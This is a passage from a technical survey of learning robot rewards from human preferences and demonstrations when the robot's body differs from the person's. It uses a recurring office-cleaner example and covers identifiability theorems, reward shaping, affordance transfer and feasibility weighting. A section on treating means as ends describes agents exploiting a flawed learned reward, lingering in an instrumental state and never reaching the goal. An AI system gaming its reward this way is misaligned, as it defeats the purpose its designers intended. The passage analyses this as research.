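The preferences in these tests came from a formula, not a person. In *Maximizing Alignment with Minimal Feedback* (2024), Tian, Wu and colleagues used a person's rankings to adjust the behaviour of a real Franka arm, without changing its body. The person wanted the robot to lift a cup by its handle, hold a fork away from the tines and pick up a bag of chips without crushing it. RAPL learned from 20 rankings per task and then generated 200 artificial ones for training. The table gives the share of 15 trials per task in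 which the person approved of the result.

| Task | Before | Learned directly from 20 rankings | RAPL with the same 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cup | 20% | 30% | 80% |
| Fork | 20% | 10% | 50% |
| Bag of chips | 40% | 40% | 70% |

With so few trials, the exact percentages are uncertain, but RAPL did better on all three tasks. Mattson and colleagues had less success with a similar method. They ranked sets of three videos from several bodies and used a simpler distance than optimal transport. Their agent did about as poorly as one trained only to recognize the goal. They couldn't tell whether the poor result came from the simpler distance or the mixed quality of their videos.

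Bobu and Peng suggest asking people to teach important features separately, before teaching the task. One way is a *feature trace*, in which a person guides the robot from a state where the feature is strong to one where it is weak. To teach a robot about scratching, the cleaner could guide its hand from pressing hard on the shelf to barely touching it. The robot would need a force sensor, because the two ends of the trace may look the same on camera.

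### Newer video-based reward models

XIRL and RAPL need a new encoder for each task. Many newer systems instead use a large model, trained on images and text, to score videos of many different tasks. *RoboReward* (2026) evaluates 22 of these models on videos of real robots with a wide range of bodies. But a model that scores these videos accurately may have been trained on videos of similar robots, so this kind of test doesn't show how accurate it would be with an unfamiliar robot.

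*RoboValue* (2026) isolates the change of body by replacing the ARX robot with a pair of UR5e arms in simulation while keeping the goals and surroundings the same. Averaged over the benchmark's 13 tasks, RoboMeter-4B and RoboFAC-7B each scored 84 on a measure the paper calls SA, ProcVLM-2B scored 73, LIV 52 and RoboReward-4B 11. None of the models received examples from the benchmark first. Scores varied by task, and RoboMeter-4B scored 100 on three tasks but only 38 on another.

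These scores don't show which models handle a new body best. That would require knowing how far each model's score fell when the robot changed, and whether the model had already seen UR5e arms in training. RoboReward-4B may also be at a disadvantage because *RoboReward* is about judging complete attempts, whereas *RoboValue* tests models that estimate value. The older X-MAGICAL experiments are much simpler, but they are better evidence of transfer because the new body was certainly absent from the training videos.

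*Causal Reward World Models* (2026) reports a bigger change of body. The system learned variables and causal relations from 20 simulated tasks with a many-jointed ShadowHand, then used them to build rewards for single robot arms in another simulator, without any trial runs to adjust the rewards. The arms succeeded 64% of the time at picking up a cube, 89% at opening a cabinet door and 80% at turning a tap. These results suggest that a reward can carry over to a different body when it is built from the right variables. But the researchers chose tasks whose important variables the system already covered, so the results don't show whether it could find the right variables for an unfamiliar task.

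### When a means becomes an end

The cleaner may fetch a stepladder every time she wipes the top shelf. A robot that learns to reward whatever leads to a clean shelf may start to value fetching the stepladder for its own sake. Fetching the stepladder is an *instrumental* goal, a means to the *terminal* goal of a clean shelf.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, show that even a slight confusion of the two can be disastrous. They distinguish the reward of a state, r, from its *value*, V\*, which measures how much reward the best policy can expect from that state onward, compared with its long-run average. A learned reward, r̂, *conflates* reward and value if, after suitable scaling and shifting, it is a mixture of both:

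c · r̂ + k = (1 − δ) · r + δ · V\*, with c > 0 and 0 < δ ≤ 1.

The number δ is the degree of conflation. (The paper writes it as β, which here already stands for how reliably people choose.)

Their three-state example can be retold with the stepladder. On an ordinary day the top shelf needs no attention and the reward is 0. About once in 30 days the shelf gets dusty and the robot puts out the stepladder. The reward that day is −1, because the stepladder is in everyone's way. The next day the robot can either clean the shelf, which earns 20 and brings back ordinary days, or leave the stepladder standing for any number of days.

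If the robot always cleans, each cycle lasts 32 days on average and earns 19 points, or 0.59 a day. Suppose the learned reward gives the stepladder +1 instead of −1, which seems small next to the 20 points for a clean shelf. Under this reward, cleaning earns 21 points in 32 days, or 0.66 a day, while leaving the stepladder out earns 1 a day. The robot therefore leaves it in the kitchen forever and never cleans the shelf. Its true reward is −1 a day, the worst possible result.

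Marklund and colleagues prove that any fixed degree of conflation, however small, has this effect in their example if the goal is valuable enough and the chances to reach it are rare enough. They expect similar trouble elsewhere when the most rewarding states are hard to revisit and the agent can stay in a state that helps it reach them but earns little true reward itself. Dusting fits this description, since nobody can keep cleaning a shelf that is already clean.

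Such errors can come from ordinary comparisons. A person may prefer a clip that ends with the stepladder in place because she expects a clean shelf to follow. Suppose she always compares two single steps from the same state and takes the future into account, while the algorithm assumes that she judges only the reward within each clip. Marklund and colleagues prove that the algorithm then learns V\* plus a constant instead of r, even with unlimited data. In the stepladder example, this leads to the worst policy whenever the clean shelf is worth more than about 1.04 points.

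They also describe a real case from the video game Montezuma's Revenge. An agent trained on a learned reward had to use a ladder to reach a key, but it climbed to the top rung and stayed there. They caution that their theorem about slight conflation covers only the simple example, and that learned rewards in practice are unlikely to be exact mixtures of reward and value.

The confusion is worse when the person and the robot have different bodies, because value depends on what an agent can do. The stepladder is valuable to the short cleaner because she can't reach the shelf without it, but it's useless to a tall robot. A reward that contained her V\* could make the robot fetch a stepladder it doesn't need. To check for this, a designer could ask her whether she would still want the stepladder out if the shelf were already clean.

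Another safeguard is to learn reward and value as separate functions, as Marklund and Van Roy do with clips. A designer can also reward progress without changing the ranking of policies by using a method that Ng, Harada and Russell published in 1999. In its simplest form, the robot gains a point when it puts out the stepladder and loses that point when it puts the stepladder away. It then earns nothing extra by leaving the stepladder standing.

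XIRL's reward is safer than a bonus for the stepladder because it is highest at the goal, so a robot that can reach the goal and stay there has no reason to stop on the way. But if the goal state does not last long, a robot might still collect more reward by waiting in a state that looks nearly finished.

### Separating what she values from what it costs her

People also weigh results against effort. Psychologists use the term *naive utility calculus* for our everyday assumption that others act when something is worth more to them than it costs. In its simplest form,

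utility = value of the result − cost of the action for this body.

The robot should learn the value from the cleaner. Her cost depends on her body, so the robot should usually use its own cost instead.

The cleaner with a bad knee can climb on a chair but rarely does. If she chooses between cleaning the top shelf and leaving it alone, with β = 1, and cleans it on 27% of days, the Boltzmann formula gives cleaning a utility of −1 relative to leaving the shelf alone. The clean shelf could have a utility of 2 and the climb a utility of −3, or the shelf could have a utility of 0 and the climb a utility of −1. The robot can't tell which is true, however long it watches her.

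The robot can learn more if her costs change while her wishes stay the same. Suppose that on some days a colleague leaves her a long-handled duster, and on those days she cleans the shelf 88% of the time. The utility of cleaning with the duster is then 2. If the duster takes no effort to use, the clean shelf is worth 2 and the climb costs 3. If the duster takes some effort, the shelf is worth more. A tall robot that can reach the shelf at a cost of 0.5 should therefore clean it, for a gain of at least 1.5. If the robot had taken −1 as its own reward for cleaning, it would have left the shelf dusty.

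To do this calculation, the designer has to express the robot's costs on the same scale as the cleaner's values. Watching her won't reveal how much battery charge a clean shelf is worth, so somebody has to decide. The designer also shouldn't replace all of her costs with the robot's, because some of the things she avoids would be just as bad if a robot did them.

| What the cleaner avoids | What the robot should count |
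|---|---|
| pain and tiredness | its own energy use and wear |
| falling off the chair | its own risk of tipping over, including the danger to people nearby |
| spending too long on the shelf | the time it keeps people waiting or blocks the kitchen |
| noise, scratches and broken vases | the same harms, at the same cost |

It isn't always obvious whether a person moves a certain way because of the task or because of her own body. If the cleaner wipes very slowly, she may be protecting the varnish or a sore shoulder. The robot could show her two videos of itself, one wiping quickly and one slowly. Neither motion would hurt her shoulder, so if she prefers the slow one, she must have another reason, and the robot should wipe slowly too.

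## When a learned reward can be trusted on a different body

A learned reward can fit everything a cleaner does and still lead a robot to do the job badly. Suppose the cleaner goes over a shelf each morning with either a cloth or a brush. The cloth leaves the shelf clean the next morning, while the brush only moves the dust around and leaves it dusty. She nearly always picks the cloth, perhaps because she wants a clean shelf, or perhaps because she just likes using a cloth.

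| Morning and tool | Clean-shelf reward | Cloth reward |
|---|---|---|
| clean, cloth | 1 | 0.9 |
| clean, brush | 1 | 0 |
| dusty, cloth | 0 | 0.9 |
| dusty, brush | 0 | 0 |

Researchers usually assume that people *discount* later rewards. With a discount factor, γ, of 0.9, a reward counts 0.9 times as much for each day it is delayed. From a dusty morning, using the cloth every day is worth a total of 9 under either reward, and using the brush every day is worth 0. From a clean morning, the cloth is worth 10 and the brush 1 under the clean-shelf reward, and the cloth is worth 9 and the brush 0 under the cloth reward. The cloth is better by 9 in every case, so both rewards predict the same behaviour, and the robot can't tell them apart however long it watches.

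Suppose the robot's gripper can't press a cloth flat enough to remove the dust, but its arm is steady enough to clean with the brush. With the clean-shelf reward, the robot uses the brush, but with the cloth reward it keeps using the cloth and leaves the shelf dusty every day.

### How one reward can hide behind another

The cloth reward comes from the clean-shelf reward by *potential shaping*, the method of Ng, Harada and Russell that lets a designer reward progress without changing the best policy. It assigns a number v(s) to every state and changes the reward to

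r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + v(s) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) · v(s′), with the sum over every next state s′.

In the example, v is −1 for a clean shelf and 0 for a dusty one. Each day's formula subtracts γ times the next morning's v, and the next day's formula adds that v back, discounted by γ. Over time, all the v terms cancel except the first morning's, which doesn't depend on what she does.

The same cancellation that makes shaping useful to a designer is a nuisance to anyone trying to infer a reward. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate an earlier result that describes all the rewards that fit one person. They assume she chooses much as a Boltzmann-rational person does, but weighs the long-run value of each action. If π(a | s) is the probability that she takes action a in state s, the rewards that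 fit are

r(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) · v(s′).

The number λ sets how much she varies her actions, and v can assign any number to each state. A kitchen with 1,000 states therefore leaves 1,000 numbers undetermined, even if the robot knows her policy perfectly.

The formula also contains P, her transition law, so the numbers cancel only for someone whose actions have the same effects as hers. A robot with a different body usually has a different transition law, and for that robot a shaping term that was harmless for her can become a real incentive.

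One way to remove the ambiguity is to allow only rewards that depend on the state, as XIRL's does. This excludes the cloth reward, which depends on the tool. It isn't always enough, because the person's actions must also make a difference to the state. Rolland and colleagues give the condition for identifying such a reward from one person, up to an added constant:

rank of all the differences T_a − T_b, stacked for a fixed action a and every other action b, = |S| − 1.

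T_a is a table of the probabilities that action a leads from each state to each other state, and |S| is the number of states. The *rank* of a table is the largest number of its rows you can choose so that none is a combination of the others. The condition means that if some states are worth more than others, her choice of action must matter in at least one state. The cloth and the brush satisfy it. Someone whose actions never affect the shelf doesn't, because she would behave the same whether she liked or disliked dust.

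Restricting the reward to states also means assuming that the true reward depends only on the state. If the cleaner dislikes the noise of a particular tool, and the state doesn't record noise, a reward on states can't represent that dislike.

### What a second person adds

The robot can also watch somebody else instead of restricting the reward. In the earlier shelf example, wiping only the lower shelves, wiping every shelf and wiping nothing score 2, 3 and 0 under "everything clean", and 2, 1 and 0 under "leave the top shelf alone". The short cleaner had no way to show which she preferred, but a taller colleague can reach the top shelf and wipes it too. With β = 1, the probability that she wipes every shelf is e³/(e² + e³ + e⁰) = 0.71 under the first reward and e¹/(e² + e¹ + e⁰) = 0.24 under the second. The probability the robot assigns to "everything clean" therefore rises from 50% to about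 74%. If she does the same for five days, it rises to over 99%, with odds of about 199 to 1.

The robot still has to know what each person can do. Suppose it watches both cleaners for five days and wrongly assumes that the short one can reach the top shelf. It then treats her not wiping that shelf as evidence, at odds of about 111 to 1, that the shelf should be left alone. This cancels most of what it learned from the other cleaner, and the robot ends up only 64% sure that the top shelf should be clean.

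A second person helps in the cloth example as well. Imagine a colleague with a weak grip, for whom the cloth fails and the brush works. If she wants a clean shelf she will mostly use the brush, whereas the cloth reward predicts the cloth. Rolland and colleagues turn this into a general test for two people who share a reward but have different transition laws. The robot can recover the reward, up to an added constant, if and only if

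rank [ I − γ₁T¹_a , I − γ₂T²_a ], stacked over every action a, = 2|S| − 1.

The superscripts and subscripts 1 and 2 refer to the two people, and I is the identity matrix. Combinations of the columns in the left half of this matrix give every shaping term that leaves one person's behaviour unchanged, and the right half does the same for the other. There are 2|S| columns, and one is always redundant because adding a constant to the reward never changes anyone's behaviour. If more than one is redundant, some other change to the reward also leaves both people's behaviour unchanged. For the cleaner and her colleague with the weak grip, the rank is 3, which is the rank required for two states. For two cleaners with identical abilities, the rank is 2, so watching the second cleaner doesn't narrow down the reward any further.

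The test extends to more people, but some parts of a reward can't be learned however many people the robot observes. Rolland and colleagues prove this for rewards that may depend on an *exogenous* variable, one that changes by itself and that none of these people can influence. For example, if none of the cleaners can adjust the heating, the robot can't learn from their behaviour how warm they would like the kitchen to be. This matters only if the robot can adjust the heating.

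### The recovered reward can be the exact opposite

The rank test assumes that the robot knows each person's policy exactly, but in practice it sees only a limited number of choices. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) gives an example that passes the test but still goes badly wrong. It has two states, which can stand for a dusty shelf and a clean one, and two actions, which can stand for leaving the shelf alone and wiping it. The true reward is 1 when the shelf is clean and 0 when it is dusty, γ is 0.9, and people choose as in Rolland and colleagues' model, with λ = 1.

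In office A, the shelf has a 75% chance of being dusty the next morning whatever the cleaner does, so she picks between her actions at random. In office B, the chance is 25%, except that leaving a dusty shelf alone raises it by a small amount, d. Any d above zero is enough to pass the rank test.

Suppose the robot learns the negative of the true reward, −1 for a clean shelf and 0 for a dusty one. This fits the behavior of the cleaner in office A perfectly, because she would act the same way under any reward that depends only on the state of the shelf. It fits the cleaner in office B almost as well. If d is 0.01, she leaves a dusty shelf alone 49.8% of the time under the true reward and 50.2% of the time under its negative. The robot would have to see well over 100,000 of these choices to tell the two rewards apart with 95% reliability.

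The robot then moves to an office where it has full control. A clean shelf always stays clean, wiping a dusty one always cleans it, and leaving a dusty one alone always keeps it dusty. With the negative reward, the robot leaves a dusty shelf alone 96% of the time. Its expected total is about 4.81 below the best possible total of about 16.2. Both figures include the model's bonus for varied behaviour. The paper's formula for the new law seems to contain a misprint, because taken literally it gives a loss of only about 1.1. The 4.81 is an average over two equally likely starts. The robot loses nothing when the shelf starts clean, and about 9.6 out of a possible 15.5 when it starts dusty.

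Restricting the reward to states wouldn't have prevented this, since the true reward and its negative both depend only on the shelf. It happened because neither cleaner had much influence over the shelf. When a robot has more influence than the people it learned from, two rewards that lead to indistinguishable behaviour in those people can lead to very different behaviour in the robot.

### How different is different enough

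Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour replace the yes-or-no rank test with a measure of the angle between the sets of rewards that fit each person's behaviour. Each set is flat, like a line or a plane, in the space of all rewards. With two states, ignoring added constants, each set is a line, and the true reward lies where the two people's lines cross. Because the data are limited, they only place the reward within a narrow band around each line. If the lines cross at a wide angle, the bands overlap in a small patch around the true reward. If the lines are nearly parallel, the overlap is long and thin and may include the negative of the true reward.

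In larger problems, two flat sets meet at several angles, called *principal angles*. The smallest is the angle between the closest pair of directions, one from each set. Repeating the search among directions at right angles to those already found gives the rest. Here the smallest angle is always zero, because added constants belong to both sets. The next one, θ₂, replaces the rank test, which is equivalent to checking whether θ₂ is above zero.

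If both people come within ε̂ of doing as well as possible under the recovered reward, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that a robot with any transition law at all loses at most

ε = ε̂ / [η · σ · sin²(θ₂/2)].

The constants η and σ depend on the problem and on how strongly people vary their actions. For the cleaner with the cloth and her colleague with the weak grip, θ₂ is about 84°, so dividing by sin²(θ₂/2) multiplies the bound by 2.2. For offices A and B with d = 0.01, θ₂ is about 0.37°, so the same division multiplies the bound by about 98,000.

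Two laws can look different without forming a wide angle. The shelf is usually dusty in office A and usually clean in office B, but the cleaners' actions have little effect on this in either office, so almost the same rewards remain possible after observing either cleaner. A change that lowers the chance of dust by the same amount for every state and action creates no angle, and the difference between the two offices departs from such a change only by the small amount d.

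A second theorem covers a reward learned from one person. A robot whose law is P then loses at most

ε_P = (2/η) · max{ 2ε̂/σ, D² sin²(θ_max) },

where θ_max is the largest principal angle between the person's law and the robot's, and D is the greatest distance between any two rewards the designer allows. If the robot's actions have nearly the same effects as hers, this angle is small and the reward is fairly safe to reuse. In the cloth example, the robot has the same law as the colleague with the weak grip, so its angle to the cleaner is also about 84°. A difference that makes a second person worth watching also makes a robot a risky place to use a reward learned from only one.

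The bounds describe the worst case and can be very large. In the usual model with λ = 1, rewards of at most 1 and γ = 0.9, one factor in the two-person bound is e²⁰, or nearly 500 million. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour acknowledge that these constants tend to be large and leave open whether they can be improved.

The researchers also tested the idea in a simulated grid, where wind sometimes pushed the agent an extra step. The wind blew north for one expert and east for the other, at the same strength. They varied that strength and collected between 1,000 and 1,000,000 demonstrations from each expert. Stronger wind widened the angle between the two laws, and the recovered reward then worked better when the wind blew south and in a windless grid where every action had a different effect. The results agree with the theorem, but few cleaners will give even 1,000 demonstrations.

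### Rewards that depend on how an action turns out

So far, a reward could depend on the state and the action but not on what happened next. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let it depend on the outcome too, which creates another kind of ambiguity. Suppose the cleaner lifts a vase to wipe under it and drops it one time in ten. One reward gives 2 points for a safe lift and takes away 8 for a drop. Another gives 0 points for a safe lift and 10 for a drop. Both average 1 point per lift, so if leaving the vase alone scores 0, both explain equally well why she usually lifts it.

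A clumsier robot drops the vase half the time. Lifting the vase now earns an average of −3 under the sensible reward, so the robot leaves it alone. Under the other reward, lifting earns an average of 5, so the robot lifts the vase whenever it can.

Skalse and Abate prove that, with rewards of this kind, no standard model of behaviour guarantees transfer to any other transition law, even one that differs in a single state. Some pairs of rewards fit the same behaviour exactly but are as different as two rewards can be under the new law. This is compatible with the theorem that a reward can safely move to a similar law, because Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour limit how far apart rewards can be. Skalse and Abate don't limit the size of rewards, and a huge reward can make a tiny difference between laws matter. If the robot dropped the vase 11% of the time instead of 10%, a hidden bonus for drops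 would have to be worth about 90 points to outweigh a single point elsewhere. A designer can reasonably assume there is no such bonus, but the observed behaviour can't confirm it.

Their paper also covers errors in the robot's model of the person. With the Boltzmann-rational model, the robot still ranks all policies correctly under the person's own law even if β is wrong. If the robot only has to find the best policy under that law, the model works for anyone who takes every action sometimes and the best ones most often. A model that assumes the person always acts optimally is not robust to any error.

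None of these models is robust to a wrong transition law. Skalse and Abate show that if the robot is mistaken about what the person's actions do, it is not guaranteed to recover the best policy for any transition law, even the person's own. In the earlier example, the robot makes this kind of mistake when it assumes that the short cleaner can wipe the top shelf, because it is wrong about what would happen if she tried.

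Skalse and Abate also find that a small error in the observed behaviour can lead to a very large error in the learned reward. Their proof relies on people who hardly care about anything, because the slightest change in how such a person acts can reverse her apparent preferences. They expect such people to be rare, and suggest that a designer could exclude very weak preferences from the start.

### Choosing whom to watch

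If some people's demonstrations are more informative than others', the robot could choose whom to watch. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study a learner that picks the transition law for an expert's next demonstration. In a laboratory, the learner might change an object's weight or a table's friction. In the office kitchen, the robot could lend the cleaner a stepladder or watch her taller colleague.

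Their algorithm first goes through all the available laws in turn to get a rough estimate of the reward. From then on, it works out how sensitive the expert's behaviour under each law would be to changes in the reward that earlier demonstrations have left uncertain, and asks for the next demonstration under the law where it is most sensitive. The short cleaner would rank low for learning about the top shelf, since she would do the same under both rewards.

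Villin and colleagues prove that after the starting phase, the worst loss across the available laws shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations. The number of available laws affects only how long the starting phase takes. For a law outside the set, there may be an additional error that more demonstrations can't remove. It comes from parts of the reward that matter under the new law but don't affect anyone's behaviour under the available ones.

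One experiment used random problems with 20 states, five actions and ten available laws. After 100 demonstrations, the results were tested under 1,000 new laws. The table gives the worst loss, multiplied by 100, for sets of laws that all differed from each other to a similar degree and for sets in which some differed much more than others.

| Method | Evenly different laws | Unevenly different laws |
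|---|---|---|
| Active choice from the start | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Active choice after a starting phase | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Every law in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Reward learned under one law | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Behaviour copied under one law | 15.05 | 20.01 |

Active choice helped most where some laws were far more informative than others. The bottom two rows show that the usual argument for learning rewards does not always hold. When all the demonstrations came from a single law, the learned reward carried over worse than a plain copy of the expert's behaviour. It carried over better only when the demonstrations covered several laws.

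Villin and colleagues also used sets of 100 random mazes in which the expert valued three goals differently. When the algorithm chose the mazes itself from the start, it did as well with 20 demonstrations as it did with 100 when it took the mazes in turn. It often chose mazes in which the expert couldn't reach any of the goals. The expert then wandered at random, which showed that it valued all the places it could reach equally. A robot may therefore learn something useful from watching a person who can't do a task, provided it knows that she can't.

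### From the theorems to a kitchen

The mathematics represents two bodies as two transition laws over the same states and actions. The robot on wheels has no action for stepping onto a chair. A designer could add one that has no effect, and add "standing on the chair" as a state the robot never enters. This works in theory for a short list of actions, but real bodies move continuously, which brings back the correspondence problem.

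The theorems also assume that the transition laws are known. A small error in estimating them can change a table's rank, so Rolland and colleagues give a version of their test for estimated laws. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that the error in an estimated angle grows at most in proportion to the errors in the laws. An error of a few degrees would hardly matter for the cleaner and her colleague with the weak grip, but it would be larger than the angle for offices A and B.

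The people being watched must also act close to optimally by the model's standard. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, as well as Villin and colleagues, extend their results to people who don't, with an added error that grows the further those people are from optimal. Villin and colleagues also assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. Their experiments, like the wind experiment, use only simulated experts in small worlds.

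The assumption that everyone shares one reward may be the hardest to check. If a tall cleaner wipes the top shelf and a short one doesn't, the short one may be unable to reach it, or she may care less about dust. Lending her a stepladder avoids this problem because the robot can then learn what she wants from her own behavior instead of guessing from her colleague's.

A designer may not need to recover the whole reward either, since Rolland and colleagues point out that an imperfectly known reward can still be good enough for a particular new setting. In the cloth example, a robot that could clean with the cloth but not with the brush would use the cloth under both rewards, so it wouldn't matter which was true. But for the robot that can clean only with the brush, the choice of tool depends on which reward is true, and the cleaner's behaviour can't show which it is.

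## When the robot cannot do what the person did

In the cloth and brush example, the robot couldn't use a cloth as the cleaner did, but it could get the shelf just as clean with a brush. Sometimes the robot has no equally good substitute. If the cleaner scrubs a stain off the top shelf and the robot can reach that high only with a duster on a pole, it can at best remove the loose dust.

If another motion would lead to the same result, the robot needs the skill to find it. Otherwise, it has to settle for a different result, so it needs to know what the cleaner thinks of results she didn't choose. Whether such a motion exists depends partly on the reward, since the pole does the same job as the cloth for someone who minds only loose dust. A careful robot would treat two results as the same only if they score about equally under every reward it still considers plausible.

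### The same result with a different hand

An object's *affordances* are the ways an agent can act on it, such as grasping or pushing it at a certain place. They differ between a hand and a gripper. A person can steady a box with a palm against one side, but a gripper with two parallel fingers needs to grip it at two opposite points no farther apart than the fingers can open.

In *ART*, Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026) had annotators mark where a person would touch each of 2,137 virtual objects to grasp, push, drag or tilt it. They then ran simulated trials to find which places worked for a gripper. The areas marked for people were generally larger, and the overlap was about a third of the two areas combined. It fell below a fifth when the researchers counted only the gripper's best places.

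The researchers trained a network to convert the human marks into places for the gripper. One part of the network rules out places the gripper can't use, and another rearranges the rest into patterns that suit two fingers. They tested it on a real robot arm with 12 objects and four kinds of action, making ten attempts at each combination, for a total of 480 attempts per method.

| What guided the gripper | All 12 objects | The four objects not in the dataset |
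|---|---|---|
| human marks, used directly | 58.3% | 58% |
| the network without human marks | 70.8% | 59% |
| the network with human marks | 86.5% | 89% |

The human marks did worse when used directly than a network trained only on the gripper's own trials, but they helped a great deal once adapted, especially with unfamiliar objects.

How much transfers from person to robot also depends on the gripper. In *Cross-Embodiment Affordance Transfer for Robotic Manipulation*, Yaseen, Thill and Raja (2026) simulated one arm with two grippers, which open to 85 and 140 millimetres. They took places that people had labelled as graspable, tried each from five directions and kept those where at least one attempt lifted the object. Two of the three mugs were too wide for the smaller gripper but not for the larger one, and a pitcher was too wide for both.

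Giving the network a description of the robot improved its predictions only slightly, by 1.18 percentage points of overlap with the places that worked. The small gain isn't surprising, since the two robots differed only in how far the gripper opened. The choice of training data mattered more. For grasps that wrap round an object, a network trained with the wide gripper and tested on the narrow one reached an overlap of 63%, but one trained with the narrow gripper and tested on the wide one reached only 27%. The narrow gripper had rarely managed such grasps, so its trials contained few successes to learn from.

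A robot can also work out its own way of doing a task by practising. Lum, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Crossing the Human-Robot Embodiment Gap with Sim-to-Real RL using One Human Demonstration*, start from a single video of a person. Their system, Human2Sim2Robot, extracts the path of the object and the position of the person's hand just before the object moves. A simulated robot starts with its hand in roughly that position and learns by reinforcement learning, with the reward

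r_t = exp(−α · d_t).

Here d_t is the total distance between three points fixed to the object and their positions at the same moment in the video. The number α sets how quickly the reward falls as d_t grows.

The researchers then ran the learned policies on a real arm with a four-fingered hand, in seven tasks with ten attempts each. The policies' success rate was 55% higher than that of a robot that replayed the person's hand motion, adjusted for the object's position, and 68% higher than that of a robot trained to imitate 30 such replays. In the hardest task, a plate lay flat on the table and was too large to grasp, so the person tilted it up against a wall, lifted it with the ring and little fingers, and put it in a dish rack. The robot, whose hand was much larger, tilted the plate with its ring finger and then gripped it between its index and middle fingers.

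Rewarding the robot for following the object's path helped it learn. When Lum and colleagues rewarded only the plate's final position, the simulated robot tried to move the plate straight there and never learned to use the wall. But the path also depends on the person's body. A robot with a suction cup could lift the plate straight off the table, and the path reward would penalize it for skipping a step that only fingers need.

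The demonstrated skill may also be one that the robot has never performed. Park, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Human-to-Robot Transfer via Bridging Representation and Action Space in VLAs*, taught a humanoid robot to open and close things, although the robot data contained no opening or closing. The robot scored 0 out of 100 for progress when trained only on robot data. It scored 29 when trained only on human demonstrations, because it made roughly the right movement but failed near the moment of contact. It scored 62.7 with their method, which uses both kinds of data and learns a shared code for actions, with separate decoders for human and robot motion.

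All these experiments test skill, not whether the robot respected anyone's preferences. In the simulated trials behind ART, a grasp succeeds if the gripper lifts the object at least five centimetres and holds it for three seconds. Picking up a cup by the rim would count as a success, even if the owner doesn't want a robot touching the part she drinks from. People's marks may well reflect such wishes, but the network isn't trained to preserve them when it adapts the marks to a gripper, because the trials it learns from measure only whether the grasp succeeds.

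### Setting aside what the robot can't follow

A robot that has many demonstrations to choose from can concentrate on those it is able to follow. Cao, Hao and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Feasibility to Imitate Demonstrators with Different Dynamics*, give the example of a seven-jointed arm that puts a book into a gap on a shelf, sometimes moving it over the other books and sometimes round them. An arm with only three working joints can go over the books but not round them, and it might hit them if it followed the route round them as closely as it could.

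Their method first trains the three-jointed arm to follow each demonstration as closely as its body allows. It adds up how far the arm strays from the demonstration, counting later errors less because they often result from earlier ones. If this total is D for a given demonstration and D_min for the one the arm follows best, the demonstration usually gets the weight

w = exp(−(D − D_min) / σ),

where σ sets how sharply the weight falls. For example, if the arm strays by 0.5 on the route over the books and 3.5 on the route round them, then with σ = 1 the weights are 1 and 0.05. The robot then learns by imitation, drawing on each demonstration in proportion to its weight. In four simulated environments and on a real arm, this earned more reward than earlier methods.

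The weights are relative, so the demonstration that the robot follows best gets a weight of 1 even if the robot follows it badly. If every video shows the cleaner climbing onto a chair, a robot on wheels still gives full weight to the climb it can copy most closely. *Feasibility-aware Imitation Learning from Observation with Multimodal Feedback* (2026) uses fixed thresholds instead. It drops each step whose feasibility is too low, and drops the whole episode if too many such steps come in a row. This avoids copying the climb, but if the climb takes long enough, the method also drops the wiping in that episode.

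These methods also discard evidence about what the demonstrator wanted. The route round the books shows that the new book belongs in the gap and the others should stay standing, just as clearly as the route over them does. The robot should account for its limits when it plans, but not when it infers what the demonstrator wanted.

Filtering can also mislead the robot about what is normal. If the cleaner wipes the shelf on nine days and uses a pole on the tenth because she is in a hurry, a robot that can only use the pole will learn from the tenth day alone.

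### Her second choice

A demonstration shows what the person likes best out of everything she could do. If the robot can't do that, it needs her ranking of the other options.

Suppose the cleaner can wipe the top shelf with a damp cloth, dust it with a pole or leave it alone. She cares only about the result. The robot knows she has all three options, but it can't wipe the shelf itself. It considers two rewards equally probable. Under reward 1, dusting with the pole is nearly as good as wiping. Under reward 2, dusting is worse than doing nothing, perhaps because the dust lands on the worktop where people prepare lunch.

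| | Wipe | Dust with the pole | Leave alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward 1 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Reward 2 | 3 | −1 | 0 |

She wipes the shelf. With β = 1, the Boltzmann formula gives this a probability of 0.71 under reward 1 and 0.94 under reward 2, so the robot now assigns 43% to reward 1 and 57% to reward 2. Wiping is her best action under either reward, but the robot's best action is to use the pole under reward 1 and to leave the shelf alone under reward 2.

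The robot learns something here only because the formula allows for people sometimes choosing something other than what they like best. Someone who thought well of the pole would sometimes use it, so her not using it counts slightly against reward 1. The more reliably she does what she likes best, the less the robot learns about her second choice. With β = 3, the beliefs would be 49% and 51%.

Watching her for longer can even mislead the robot. If she wipes the shelf five days in a row, a robot that assumes β = 1 becomes 80% sure of reward 2 and leaves the shelf alone. But if she hardly ever lapses, she will wipe the shelf every day under either reward, so the robot is wrong to take her consistency as a sign that she dislikes the pole.

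After one day, using the pole is worth 0.43 × 2 − 0.57 × 1 = 0.29 on average, and leaving the shelf alone is worth 0. The pole is slightly better, even though the robot estimates a 0.57 chance that she would disapprove. If the robot asks first, it can use the pole when she approves and leave the shelf alone when she doesn't. Asking is therefore worth 0.43 × 2 = 0.86 on average, before subtracting a penalty for asking.

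This assumes that her answer is always right. If she answers "the pole or nothing?" as unreliably as she acts, again with β = 1, she says "the pole" 88% of the time under reward 1 and 27% under reward 2. Asking is then worth 0.60, still about twice as much as using the pole without asking. The robot would learn just as much by watching her on a day when the cloths have run out, because she would then have the same two options as the robot.

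### Ask, do part, stop or hand over

In this example, asking is better than using the pole as long as the penalty for asking is less than 0.57 points, or 0.31 if her answers are unreliable. The penalty is mostly for interrupting her, and one answer may settle the matter for a long time. If she gives a reliable answer and her wishes stay the same for 30 working days, asking at the start is worth up to 17 points more than using the pole every day. The question should be about something the robot can do. If it asks "Should I clean the top shelf?", she might say yes because she is imagining a damp cloth rather than the pole.

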